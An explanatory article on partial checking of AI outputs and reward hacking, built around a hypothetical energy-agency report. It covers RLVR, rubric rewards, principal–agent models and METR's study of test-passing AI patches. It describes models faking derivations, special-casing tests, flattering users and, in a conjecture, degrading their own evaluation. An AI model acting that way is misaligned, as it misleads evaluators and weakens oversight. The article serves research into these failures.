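# Partial checking of AI outputs and the gaming of what goes unchecked

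## What does it mean to check only part of an AI's output?

Partial checking means verifying some qualities of an AI's output and judging the rest by impression. Most evaluation of AI work is partial, because fully checking a long piece of work can take as much effort as doing it. Partial checking has its largest effects when the verdicts are used for training. A language model trained on them gets better at whatever earned approval. The qualities that nobody verified may also improve, but they may instead get worse, or the model may learn to imitate them.

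Suppose a regional energy agency asks a language model whether a heat-pump subsidy reduced household gas use. The model returns an eight-page report with a Python script that cleans the meter readings, twenty citations to earlier studies, and a calculation whose result is that households with the subsidy used 11 per cent less gas. The agency's analyst has one afternoon to decide whether to accept the report.

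| Part of the report | What the analyst verifies | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Script | It runs and passes a set of automated tests | A colleague could understand it and change it next year |
| Citations | Each cited study exists | Each study supports the sentence that cites it |
| Calculation | The final figure matches one that the agency's statisticians already hold | The steps on the page are valid and lead to that figure |

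Passing the tests is a *checked dimension* of this report, meaning a quality that the evaluator verifies and that affects approval or reward. Spelling would not be a checked dimension if the analyst ran a spelling checker but ignored the result. An *unchecked dimension* is a quality the evaluator cares about but does not verify, such as whether a colleague could maintain the script.

The analyst may notice parts of an output that she doesn't check. She will glance at the derivation, and a tidy one will please her more than a muddled one. A quality she never verifies can therefore sway her decision through its appearance, so imitating that quality can be rewarded.

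A more diligent analyst could take fewer things on trust, but she could hardly check everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reward given to an AI system with a contract between people, and argue that both leave things out for the same reasons. Drafters cannot foresee every circumstance. Drafting and enforcing more terms costs money, and some qualities are too expensive for any enforcer to verify. An order for 100 pounds of peas at a fixed price may look complete, but it leaves out the condition of the peas, which could arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

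### How approval becomes a training signal

Unlike the analyst's verdict on one report, verdicts collected during training change the model. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in stages known as post-training, one of which is reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces several responses to a prompt, some procedure assigns each response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers obtain the reward in three main ways.

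Human rating is the oldest of these checks for chatbots. In the standard method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), people compare responses and mark which they prefer, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and the reward model's scores are used to train the chatbot. The scores can reflect anything that shaped the raters' preferences, including impressions of things they did not verify. If raters prefer reports with confident derivations and do not follow the steps, the reward model will tend to give higher scores to confident reports. Lambert treats such a score as a proxy because labellers in a controlled setting stand in for the people who will later use the model.

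Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards from automatic checks, such as matching a final answer against a key or running code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, summarizes the idea as "check the destination, skip the path". The model needs no worked example to copy, because it tries its own approaches and training reinforces those that reach the right result.

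*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that developers pair with verifiable rewards. It compares each response with others to the same prompt. Suppose the model attempts the gas calculation eight times and two attempts match the answer key. Those two receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0, so the average is 0.25. The matching attempts are 0.75 above the average and the rest are 0.25 below it. The algorithm divides these differences by the spread of the group's rewards to get each attempt's score, then makes the two matching attempts more likely and the other six less likely. If one matching attempt contains a sound derivation and the other contains a lucky guess with some algebra written around it, both receive the same positive score, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

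A *rubric reward* is a score for how well an output meets a written list of criteria, usually judged by a language model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using such checklists as training signals, and they suit work with no single right answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a common form of the calculation. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault, and the judge decides whether each criterion holds. The response earns the absolute value of the weight for each desirable criterion it meets and each fault it avoids. The total is then divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

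For the gas report, a rubric might give 5 points for stating the saving per household, 3 for explaining how the comparison households were chosen, and minus 2 for uncited claims. A report that states the saving, skips the explanation and cites everything scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. The score does not depend on whether the explanation would have been true or whether the citations are apt.

Developers mix these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model family from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek uses rubric-guided judging instead of a conventional reward model built on many human annotations.

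*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to the energy agency's case. It describes training a model to write long research answers with citations, using a citation reward in addition to a rubric. Forty per cent of the citation reward depends on whether the citations point to passages the model retrieved, and sixty per cent depends on a judge model's verdicts about whether those passages are relevant to the claims and support them. This checks much more than the analyst's test of whether a source exists, but a passage from a badly run study can still earn full marks. A separate reward counts search queries and reaches its maximum at three, so three pointless searches score as high on it as three good ones.

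An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, while a *process reward* depends on the steps or reasons that led to it. This distinction applies to all three methods. Checking the 11 per cent against the statisticians' figure gives an outcome reward, and scoring each line of the derivation would give a process reward. A process reward makes the derivation a checked dimension, but requires something that can judge derivations.

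### Wrong checks and narrow checks

The term "bad check" tends to cover two different failures. One is a *verifier error*, a wrong verdict on the very thing the check is meant to examine. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the standard case of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they leave out. If the analyst's tests include no household with a missing meter reading, for example, they can accept a script that crashes when it reaches one. A verifier can also reject correct output, as when a crude answer checker rejects 0.5 because the key has 1/2.

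A *coverage gap* consists of the qualities that no check examines. It can exist even if every check works perfectly. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct script and rejects every faulty one. Because the tests don't check maintainability, they could still accept 900 lines of copied fragments that nobody at the agency will dare to edit.

Let c be 1 if the script is correct and 0 if not, let m be 1 if it is maintainable and 0 if not, and let R be the reward that the tests assign. A verifier error is any case where R differs from c. Better tests can fix these errors, but even if R always equals c, it is the same whether m is 1 or 0. Developers can either check maintainability separately or accept that it goes unchecked. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the related point that being able to verify outcomes does not settle what to reward.

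Mahmoud and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for rubrics. They call it verifier failure when the judge marks a criterion as met but stronger judges disagree, and a rubric-design limitation when the rubric itself favours responses that are worse overall.

Whether a missed flaw counts as a verifier error or a coverage gap depends on what the check was for. As Gupta and Joshi note, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer meant the reward to reflect valid reasoning. If the designer meant to check only the answer, the verdict is correct and the flawed steps lie in the coverage gap. Anyone who reports that a verifier failed should therefore first say what it was meant to check.

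An *audit* can expose either failure. It is a more expensive but more reliable judgement that the evaluator applies to a sample of outputs, such as a senior programmer reading one script in fifty. What it finds depends on the auditor's instructions, so an audit that looks only for bugs won't improve maintainability.

Either failure can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the intended result gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Reward hacking can persist on new examples too, because the model has learned to score well on a measure that doesn't quite match the goal.

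A coverage gap does not by itself produce reward hacking. Training on tests alone could leave maintainability unchanged, or improve it. Much depends on how the checked and unchecked qualities are connected. They are *substitutes* if work on one makes the other harder to achieve, as when a page limit forces a choice between more citations and a fuller derivation. They are *complements* if work on one makes the other easier, as when splitting a script into clear functions also makes its bugs easier to find. Economists' models of workers who divide their effort among several tasks depend on this difference.

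### Neglect and faking

An unchecked quality can suffer in two ways. *Neglect* means putting less effort into that quality without disguising the result. For example, the script might have no comments, or the calculation might jump from the data to the 11 per cent. *Faking* means making the output appear to have a quality it lacks. The script's comments might describe safeguards it doesn't have, or the AI might invent a derivation after it already has the figure.

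Faking a derivation does different damage from neglecting it. An evaluator who glances at a neglected derivation can see that steps are missing, but a glance at a faked one leaves her more confident than she should be, and only following the steps would correct her. Faking therefore makes quick impressions less reliable, and evaluators depend on those impressions for everything they do not verify. If nothing about the derivation affects approval, leaving it out takes the least effort and faking it would be wasted work. Faking helps win approval when approval depends on how the derivation looks.

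A formal check can still leave part of an output unchecked if its criteria are loose. Shao and colleagues observe that a response can satisfy a criterion such as "should discuss benchmarks" by mentioning them superficially or with invented facts. The criterion is easy to satisfy because it tests only whether the response mentions benchmarks.

"Faking" here describes the output and doesn't imply an intent to deceive, as it would in ordinary speech. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training step without reference to motive, as an update that raises the likelihood of solutions that received a positive reward and lowers the likelihood of incorrect ones. Among the eight attempts at the gas calculation, the guess wrapped in algebra needed no plan behind it. It happened to match the key, so training made responses like it more common. Neglect can arise the same way, since code that passes the tests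 earns the same reward with or without comments.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar distinction. They reserve "strongly strategic" for imagined systems that would rewrite their own reward functions or manipulate people. "Weakly strategic" behaviour requires only that the stated reward differ from what people value, which is common. A model could in principle also fake deliberately, but the definition doesn't require it.

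### The faking threshold and relocation

Whether training produces real quality or an imitation of it depends partly on which is easier for the system. The *faking threshold* is the level of capability at which faking a quality becomes easier than supplying it. For a language model, difficulty can mean the length of text it must generate, the number of searches it must run, or how rarely a suitable response turns up among its attempts. A weak model may be unable to work backwards from a known figure to a plausible derivation, so it can produce a convincing one only by deriving the figure. A stronger model may be able to write a plausible derivation for any figure. But greater capability also makes honest derivation easier, and the difficulty of faking won't necessarily fall faster. Some qualities may have no faking threshold at any attainable level of capability.

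A new check can raise the standard an output must meet to pass. If the analyst only looks at whether citations are present, the model can pass with an invented title. If she also confirms that each study exists, the model has to cite a real one on a relevant subject. If she opens the study and looks for the claim, the easiest way to pass may be to find a study that contains it.

The check may also affect other parts of the report. *Relocation* is a rise in neglect or faking on one dimension caused by a check on another. Suppose the analyst's verdicts do feed into training, and she starts reading the cited studies. When the model uses more of its searches and length on apt citations, it has less of both left for the calculation, and the attempts she approves may be those with an invented derivation. Training could then improve the citations while making the calculation worse. The check could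 also make an honest calculation easier, because a model that has to retrieve and use the right studies has better data and methods to hand. Or the model may have been inventing derivations at the same rate all along, in which case the new check has relocated nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the same unchecked quality with and without the added check.

The main question about any added check is whether it raises the faking threshold for the whole report or only changes which part the system games. The faking threshold is the level of capability above which a system can fake a report with less effort than it would take to produce a real one.

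## Why does rewarding the checked part change the unchecked parts?

Rewarding one quality tends to harm another if the two are substitutes and help it if they are complements. A stronger reward for passing tests could therefore make scripts either less readable or more readable. Economists described both cases for human workers in 1991. Later papers applied the idea to AI, and one argues that neglect of unchecked qualities is inevitable, though that conclusion depends heavily on how the paper models effort.

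### How a reward moves effort

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure part of their work. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to take time away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the narrow skills on standardized tests.

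In the model, a worker (the agent) divides effort between activities for an employer (the principal). For a teacher, let t₁ be effort on basic skills and t₂ be effort on higher-order thinking. Together they bring the employer a benefit B and cost the teacher C. The employer sees only measurements of effort, which contain random error, so she pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each measurement.

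The teacher adds effort to an activity until the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more small unit of effort, equals the commission for that unit. For basic skills this gives α₁ = C₁, where α₁ is the commission and C₁ is the marginal cost. If the employer raises α₁, the teacher spends more effort on basic skills. This can change the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking, even though the pay for it stays the same.

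Holmström and Milgrom write C₁₂ for how much harder it becomes to do more of one activity as a teacher does more of another. If C₁₂ is positive, the activities are substitutes, as when test preparation leaves less time for creative work. If it is negative, they are complements, as when drilling grammar makes essays easier to teach. If it is zero, rewarding basic skills does not affect the rest of the teaching.

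Suppose that higher-order thinking cannot be measured at all, so it earns no commission. Holmström and Milgrom assume that teachers will do some of it anyway, since otherwise a test-based reward would have nothing to displace. The best commission on basic skills is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefit from a little more of each activity. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each activity's marginal cost rises as the teacher does more of it. The denominator reduces the commission when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). The numerator is the value of basic skills minus the value of the higher-order thinking that the commission displaces. When the activities are complements, the subtraction becomes an addition and the commission should be higher. When they are close substitutes and higher-order thinking matters a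 great deal, the numerator can be negative, and the teacher should then get no commission even if the test is perfectly accurate.

The formula includes the interaction between the activities in the teacher's costs, but not in the employer's benefit. So a combination of activities won't necessarily be supplied just because it is valuable to the employer. The energy agency may get far more from a script that is both correct and maintainable than from one that is only correct, but that doesn't make maintainability any easier to supply.

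Holmström and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he is courteous or careful. They assume that the builder can move his effort freely between speed and care, that he will do some work without a bonus, and that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if he takes no care at all. Any bonus for speed then draws all his effort away from care, so the best contract is a fixed price. This version of the model treats all activities as equal substitutes. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that it leaves out complements, so the fixed-price result doesn't cover them.

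### Substitutes and complements in numbers

A small example shows how much depends on the interaction. Let e₁ be the effort that goes into passing tests and e₂ the effort that goes into making a script maintainable. The agent gains b₁ per unit of the first and b₂ per unit of the second. Since nobody checks maintainability, b₂ stands for whatever produces some of it anyway, such as a programmer's pride or a language model's habits from reading well-kept code. The agent chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise

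b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − γe₁e₂.

The squared terms make each further unit of effort more expensive than the last. The final term makes the two kinds of effort interact, and γ is the C₁₂ of Holmström and Milgrom's model. At the best choice, a little more effort of either kind brings in exactly what it costs, so b₁ = e₁ + γe₂ and b₂ = e₂ + γe₁. Solving the pair gives

e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁) / (1 − γ²).

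The table holds b₂ at 1 and raises only the reward for passing tests.

| Reward for passing tests (b₁) | Maintainability effort, substitutes (γ = 0.5) | Maintainability effort, independent (γ = 0) | Maintainability effort, complements (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

In the substitutes column, doubling the reward for tests reduces the effort on maintainability to zero. The agent still values maintainability as much as before, since b₂ is unchanged, but the extra work on tests makes work on maintainability too burdensome to be worthwhile. In the complements column, the same doubling increases the effort on maintainability by a third.

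The sign of γ therefore determines whether the unchecked quality suffers, and its size determines by how much. Nobody can infer either from the reward, so an evaluator who knows only that developers trained a language model on tests cannot tell whether its scripts became harder to maintain.

### What counts as effort for a language model?

The comparison with a teacher needs some justification, because a language model isn't paid and doesn't get tired. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human agents have their own preferences, whereas an AI system's goal comes from its designer. They still think the multitask result carries over, because a stated reward that covers only some tasks can degrade performance on the others. In their example of a self-driving car, it may be reasonable to reward fast arrival without speeding or crashing. Rewarding the car for making room for other drivers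 is much harder, and a strong reward for fast arrival could make it less likely to do so.

Applying Holmström and Milgrom's work to AI also requires a counterpart to their cost interactions. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) compare these interactions to the constraints created by a model's limited abilities. They describe an output as a list of characteristics, which these constraints link together. They suggest, for example, that some models may be unable to avoid hallucinations without getting worse in other respects.

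For the gas report, the shared resource could be the eight pages, the number of searches, or the amount of text the model may generate before it answers. But rewarding one quality can change another even when they don't compete for a resource, because training makes whatever the rewarded attempts have in common more common. If the scripts that pass the tests are also well organized, training will tend to produce more well-organized scripts, but if they pass by handling each test as a special case, it will tend to produce more scripts that do that.

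On this reading, γ describes which qualities occur together in high-scoring attempts. It can differ between tasks and models, and it can change during training, because a model that happens to find a shortcut may no longer need good organization to pass tests.

Faking needs a slightly different model from the neglect described above. Holmström sets one out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The employer measures x = e₁ + e₂ but values only e₁, the real work. Holmström calls e₂ "manipulation" because it raises the measurement and produces nothing of value. The worker may dislike manipulating, but if the employer rewards x strongly enough, he will do both. Beyond that point, a stronger reward increases both.

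In the model of neglect, the damage occurs because some parts go unchecked, whereas in the model of manipulation it occurs because the measurement itself is flawed, as when invented steps impress the analyst as much as genuine ones.

### When does the loss outweigh the gain?

Improving a checked quality may still be worth some loss in an unchecked one. The agency might accept a less readable script if the old one gave wrong answers. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions under which the losses must eventually outweigh the gains.

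In the model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and having more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. The AI system's reward depends on fewer than L of these attributes, and the system increases that reward step by step for as long as it can.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers reward only those two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point.

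Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards what earns reward, all four reach 5 and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. But the reward can still rise. It peaks when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, which brings the total down to 14.1. Until the total peaks, both it and the reward are rising, so someone watching either one would think the system was improving.

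Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a system settles in a final state, every attribute left out of the reward is at its minimum. As they note, that may not even be a bad outcome. For a guarantee of harm they need two further conditions:

- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
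- The minimum of at least one unrewarded attribute is low enough.

When both conditions hold, optimisation eventually makes utility arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the designers reward and whatever algorithm the system uses. Diminishing returns make the first condition likely. For example, it holds if the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. This assumes that each attribute contributes separately to total utility and total resource use, and that each unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

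The minimum deserves more attention because it separates cases that look alike. If a script is impossible to maintain, the agency can throw it away and pay for another, so the loss is limited. An invented derivation could cost much more, because the agency might pay for years of subsidies based on a saving that never happened.

The assumptions about utility and resources are harder to accept for written work. In a published review for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not justify assuming that utility rises with every attribute. More comments in a script, for instance, help a colleague only up to a point.

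A bigger problem is that the resource constraint treats every attribute as using up room, so lowering one always makes space for another. But if clear organization is what enables a model to pass difficult tests, making the script less organized frees no room. The theorem does not cover qualities that support each other this strongly, and an evaluator would need to find out whether two qualities do.

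*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that when the possible states are bounded, so that no quality can fall forever, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if people would regard some state on the Pareto frontier as catastrophic. The Pareto frontier consists of the states that no other possible state beats on every attribute at once. A report with flawless tests and a fabricated derivation could lie on that frontier, provided that no possible report is better on every quality. The theorem establishes when a catastrophic proxy exists, but not whether the particular checks a developer has chosen amount to one.

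Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete reward can help at first. They assume that the system wastes no resources and that the designers reward the attributes that matter most at the starting point, relative to the resources each uses. Any increase in the reward then also increases utility, as long as the system stays close enough to where it began. The same reward can therefore help for a while and hurt later, so a measurement taken early in training may be a poor guide to the final result.

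### Is neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further. They argue that an optimized AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out, regardless of the training method. Their main proposition carries the title "Inevitability of Distortion", and it rests on four axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny:

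- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.

Wang and Huang use a fifth axiom, about agents that use tools, only in a later result. They also assume that effort on a dimension improves it with diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities. The agent doesn't have to calculate that sum, so the argument assumes nothing about what goes on inside a language model.

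The main reason is how the agent weights each quality. Let wᵢ be the true value of quality i to the person and rᵢ the reward for it. The agent's weight on a checked quality is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and its weight on an unchecked quality is only (1 − λ)wᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the *alignment gap*, which is how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the person's goals as the agent has absorbed them. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

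The proposition then follows because the weight on every unchecked quality is multiplied by 1 − λ, while the weight on every checked quality falls proportionally less or rises. The budget is fixed, so effort moves from the unchecked qualities to the checked ones. Each unchecked quality gets less effort than in the ideal split, and the output has less total value.

Wang and Huang use the same weights to derive a *distortion index*, Dᵢ, which is the agent's weight on a quality divided by that quality's true value. For an unchecked quality, the index is always 1 − λ, the lowest value it takes. They hope developers will calculate it before releasing a system, since developers can inspect a reward model in a way that no employer can inspect a manager's judgement. For example, if raters have trouble telling correct but unwelcome answers from pleasant mistakes, the reward model will overvalue user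 satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the index will predict that the system flatters users.

A checked quality can get more effort than in the ideal split even when its index is below 1, contrary to what Wang and Huang state. Suppose four equally valuable qualities have square-root returns to effort, the alignment gap is 0.8, and only one quality is checked, with a reward weight of 0.9. The checked quality has an index of 0.92, but solving the model gives it 88 per cent of the effort, compared with 25 per cent in the ideal split. Its share depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities, which are all 0.2. Developers could still use the index to compare equally valuable qualities, but a value below 1 doesn't show that a quality gets too little effort.

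### What one more check does

We can use the same model to see what happens when an evaluator adds checks one at a time. Suppose the gas report has four equally valuable qualities: a correct script, a maintainable script, apt citations and a valid derivation. Each quality equals the square root of the effort it receives, and total effort is 1. The alignment gap is again 0.8, and each checked quality has a reward weight of 1.

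A checked quality then has a weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and an unchecked one 0.2. With square-root returns, the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, 1 to 0.04. If one of the four qualities is checked, it gets 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.04), or 89.3 per cent of the effort, and each of the other three gets 3.6 per cent. The figures below are calculated from Wang and Huang's equations and do not appear in their paper.

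| Qualities checked | Effort on each unchecked quality | Total quality | Weakest quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.51 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.84 | 0.11 |
| 4 | none left unchecked | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Suppose the analyst first tests only the script, then also checks the citations. The quality of the citations rises from 0.19 to 0.69, and total quality rises from 1.51 to 1.66, but maintainability and the derivation each fall from 0.19 to 0.14. If she adds a check on maintainability, the derivation falls again, to 0.11. An added check can therefore raise total quality while the unchecked parts get worse through neglect, which is a form of relocation.

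Whether the analyst should be pleased depends on how the report's qualities combine. If its value is the sum of those qualities, every check after the first is worth having. If the report is only as good as its worst part, the second and third checks make it worse, and it recovers only with the fourth. A policy report may be closer to the second case, because apt citations don't help much if the 11 per cent figure is wrong.

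The table also shows a weakness in the model. With no checks, a case Wang and Huang's definitions exclude, every weight shrinks by the same factor, so their proportions stay correct and the agent divides its effort perfectly. Total quality is 2.00, as high as with all four checks. This happens because the agent always uses its whole budget, so a check can redirect effort but never increase it. In practice, developers add checks largely because an AI model's unaided attempts aren't good enough.

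The conclusion about relocation depends on that one assumption. Suppose instead that the agent can use as much effort as it likes but loses half a point for each unit. Each checked quality is then 1 and each unchecked one is 0.2, however many checks there are. Adding a check improves the quality it covers and doesn't change the others. The unchecked qualities are still poor, but checking other qualities no longer causes this.

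A language model may fall anywhere between these cases. Under a strict page limit, its budget is nearly fixed. If it can write more or search more often, a new check may lead it to do extra work. Finite resources alone don't imply that the model moves effort from the unchecked parts to the checked ones, because a limit it never reaches doesn't force it to choose between them.

The case for inevitability is weaker still when effort on one quality also improves others. Wang and Huang leave this possibility out of their equations, but they concede that reasoning effort might improve accuracy and coherence together, and that unchecked qualities can then "free-ride" on checked ones. They maintain that some underinvestment will persist as long as the correlation is imperfect, but they do not prove this for correlated qualities.

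Even if Wang and Huang are right, underinvestment means that a quality falls short of an ideal, and it can do so while improving. In the earlier example with γ = −0.5, raising the reward for tests from 1 to 2 raised the effort on maintainability from 2 to 2.67. That effort would have reached 4 if the reward for maintainability had also been 2, so maintainability improved but was still underprovided. Wang and Huang's proposition concerns the shortfall from the ideal, whereas a developer deciding whether to add a check usually needs to know whether the unchecked quality will get better or worse than it is now.

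Their result about tools has a similar gap. Under the fifth axiom, an agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities worth checking, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact. If one pair in five interacts, 10 tools give at least 19 qualities and 40 give at least 196. One check per tool would cover about half of the 19 and a fifth of the 196. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero when spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They also argue that a single overall score would not restore coverage.

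Wang and Huang then infer that reward hacking grows worse without limit, but their model does not support this. With the same values as in the table, one check on four qualities leaves the total at 76 per cent of the best possible, while one check on a hundred qualities leaves it at 93 per cent. This is because a single reward of the same strength can draw only a limited amount of effort away from the other 99 qualities. The problem would grow if the reward for the few checked qualities became stronger as the number of unchecked ones increased. That may well happen, but it needs a separate argument. Wang and Huang propose testing whether an AI model with more tools gets worse at what nobody evaluates, but they leave the experiment to future work.

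### A conjectured threshold

All of these calculations assume a fixed evaluation that the agent adapts to. Wang and Huang also consider an agent that makes its work harder to evaluate, for example by producing outputs too complex for the evaluator to follow. They suggest that an agent puts all its effort into the work until its capability reaches a critical level. Beyond that level, it puts some effort into weakening the evaluation, because further work brings diminishing returns while weakening the evaluation brings increasing returns. For a range of capabilities above the critical level, a more capable agent might even produce worse results for the person it works for.

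Wang and Huang present this as a conjecture. It needs the extra assumption that evaluation coverage never increases as agents become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. It also needs the agent to invest in degrading the evaluation. They give a partial argument for why the returns to honest work and to obstruction might cross, but they haven't verified the condition that would complete the proof.

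The conjectured level also differs from the faking threshold, the point at which inventing a derivation is easier for a model than finding one. A model could reach that threshold without any change in the analyst's ability to check derivations.

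## What happens to code when only its tests are checked?

In the largest comparison so far, programmers reviewing AI-written code that had passed its tests rejected about half of it. That doesn't establish that training on tests made the code worse. Quality has also improved between some generations of models, and only a few experiments have looked at the effect of training itself.

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The energy agency's tests could miss errors on untested inputs, poor readability, and damage to another program that uses the same files. They could also miss a breach of the agency's conventions, such as a new function for reading dates when everyone else uses an existing one. Tests also often omit security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites a benchmark in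 which attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly.

### How often do maintainers accept code that passes?

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems reported in open-source projects. An AI model receives the report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and an automatic grader runs the tests that came with the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people screened for unfair tests.

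In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, a programmer who looks after the code and decides which changes to merge. In March 2026 METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, compared maintainers' decisions with the grader's. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, though some may have guessed from its style.

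Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also included 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejections.

On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment for human patches, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

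Some features of the study favoured the models, since METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed stray debugging files from the patches. Other features may have made the models look worse. For example, the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches from their project's history, which would raise the baseline and widen the gap. The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

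The gap would be misleading if the tests had rejected many good patches, because METR counted those patches as rejected by the maintainers too. To check, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some of these reasons point to verifier errors and others to coverage gaps.

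| Main reason for rejection | What was wrong | How the tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch has bugs or doesn't resolve the issue | Verifier error |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages another part of the project | Verifier error if the tests were meant to protect that part, otherwise a coverage gap |
| Code quality | The patch is wordy or ignores the project's standards | Coverage gap |

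Because METR sorted rejections by their main reason, a patch in the first row may have been badly written as well.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. They accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without working properly. They accepted not many more from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on it than the Anthropic models. So something the benchmark never tests can still improve, although Anthropic may have rewarded code quality during training.

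METR's study followed a smaller comparison on harder tasks. METR (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on issues whose human fixes averaged more than 500 changed lines, versus about 17 in the later study. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) attributes this to poor test coverage, formatting and general code quality. The comparison covered only 18 tasks from two projects, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

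### Is the gap a sign of gaming?

A model could produce this gap without gaming the tests. It might lack the skill to write clean code, or nobody might have told it what the project expects. A capable programmer in her first week on a project could also write patches that work but break its conventions. She would get comments and revise her patches, whereas the models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review.

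METR's result shows that passing tests is a poor guide to whether a patch is ready to merge. It doesn't show whether rewarding a model for passing tests causes this, because METR compared two judgements of the same finished patches, not the same model with and without that reward.

The trend over time is more relevant, because if training on tests steadily displaced quality, the gap between the grader's scores and the maintainers' might widen as models improve. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction. METR considers the evidence for a widening gap weak, and even a clear trend could have other causes.

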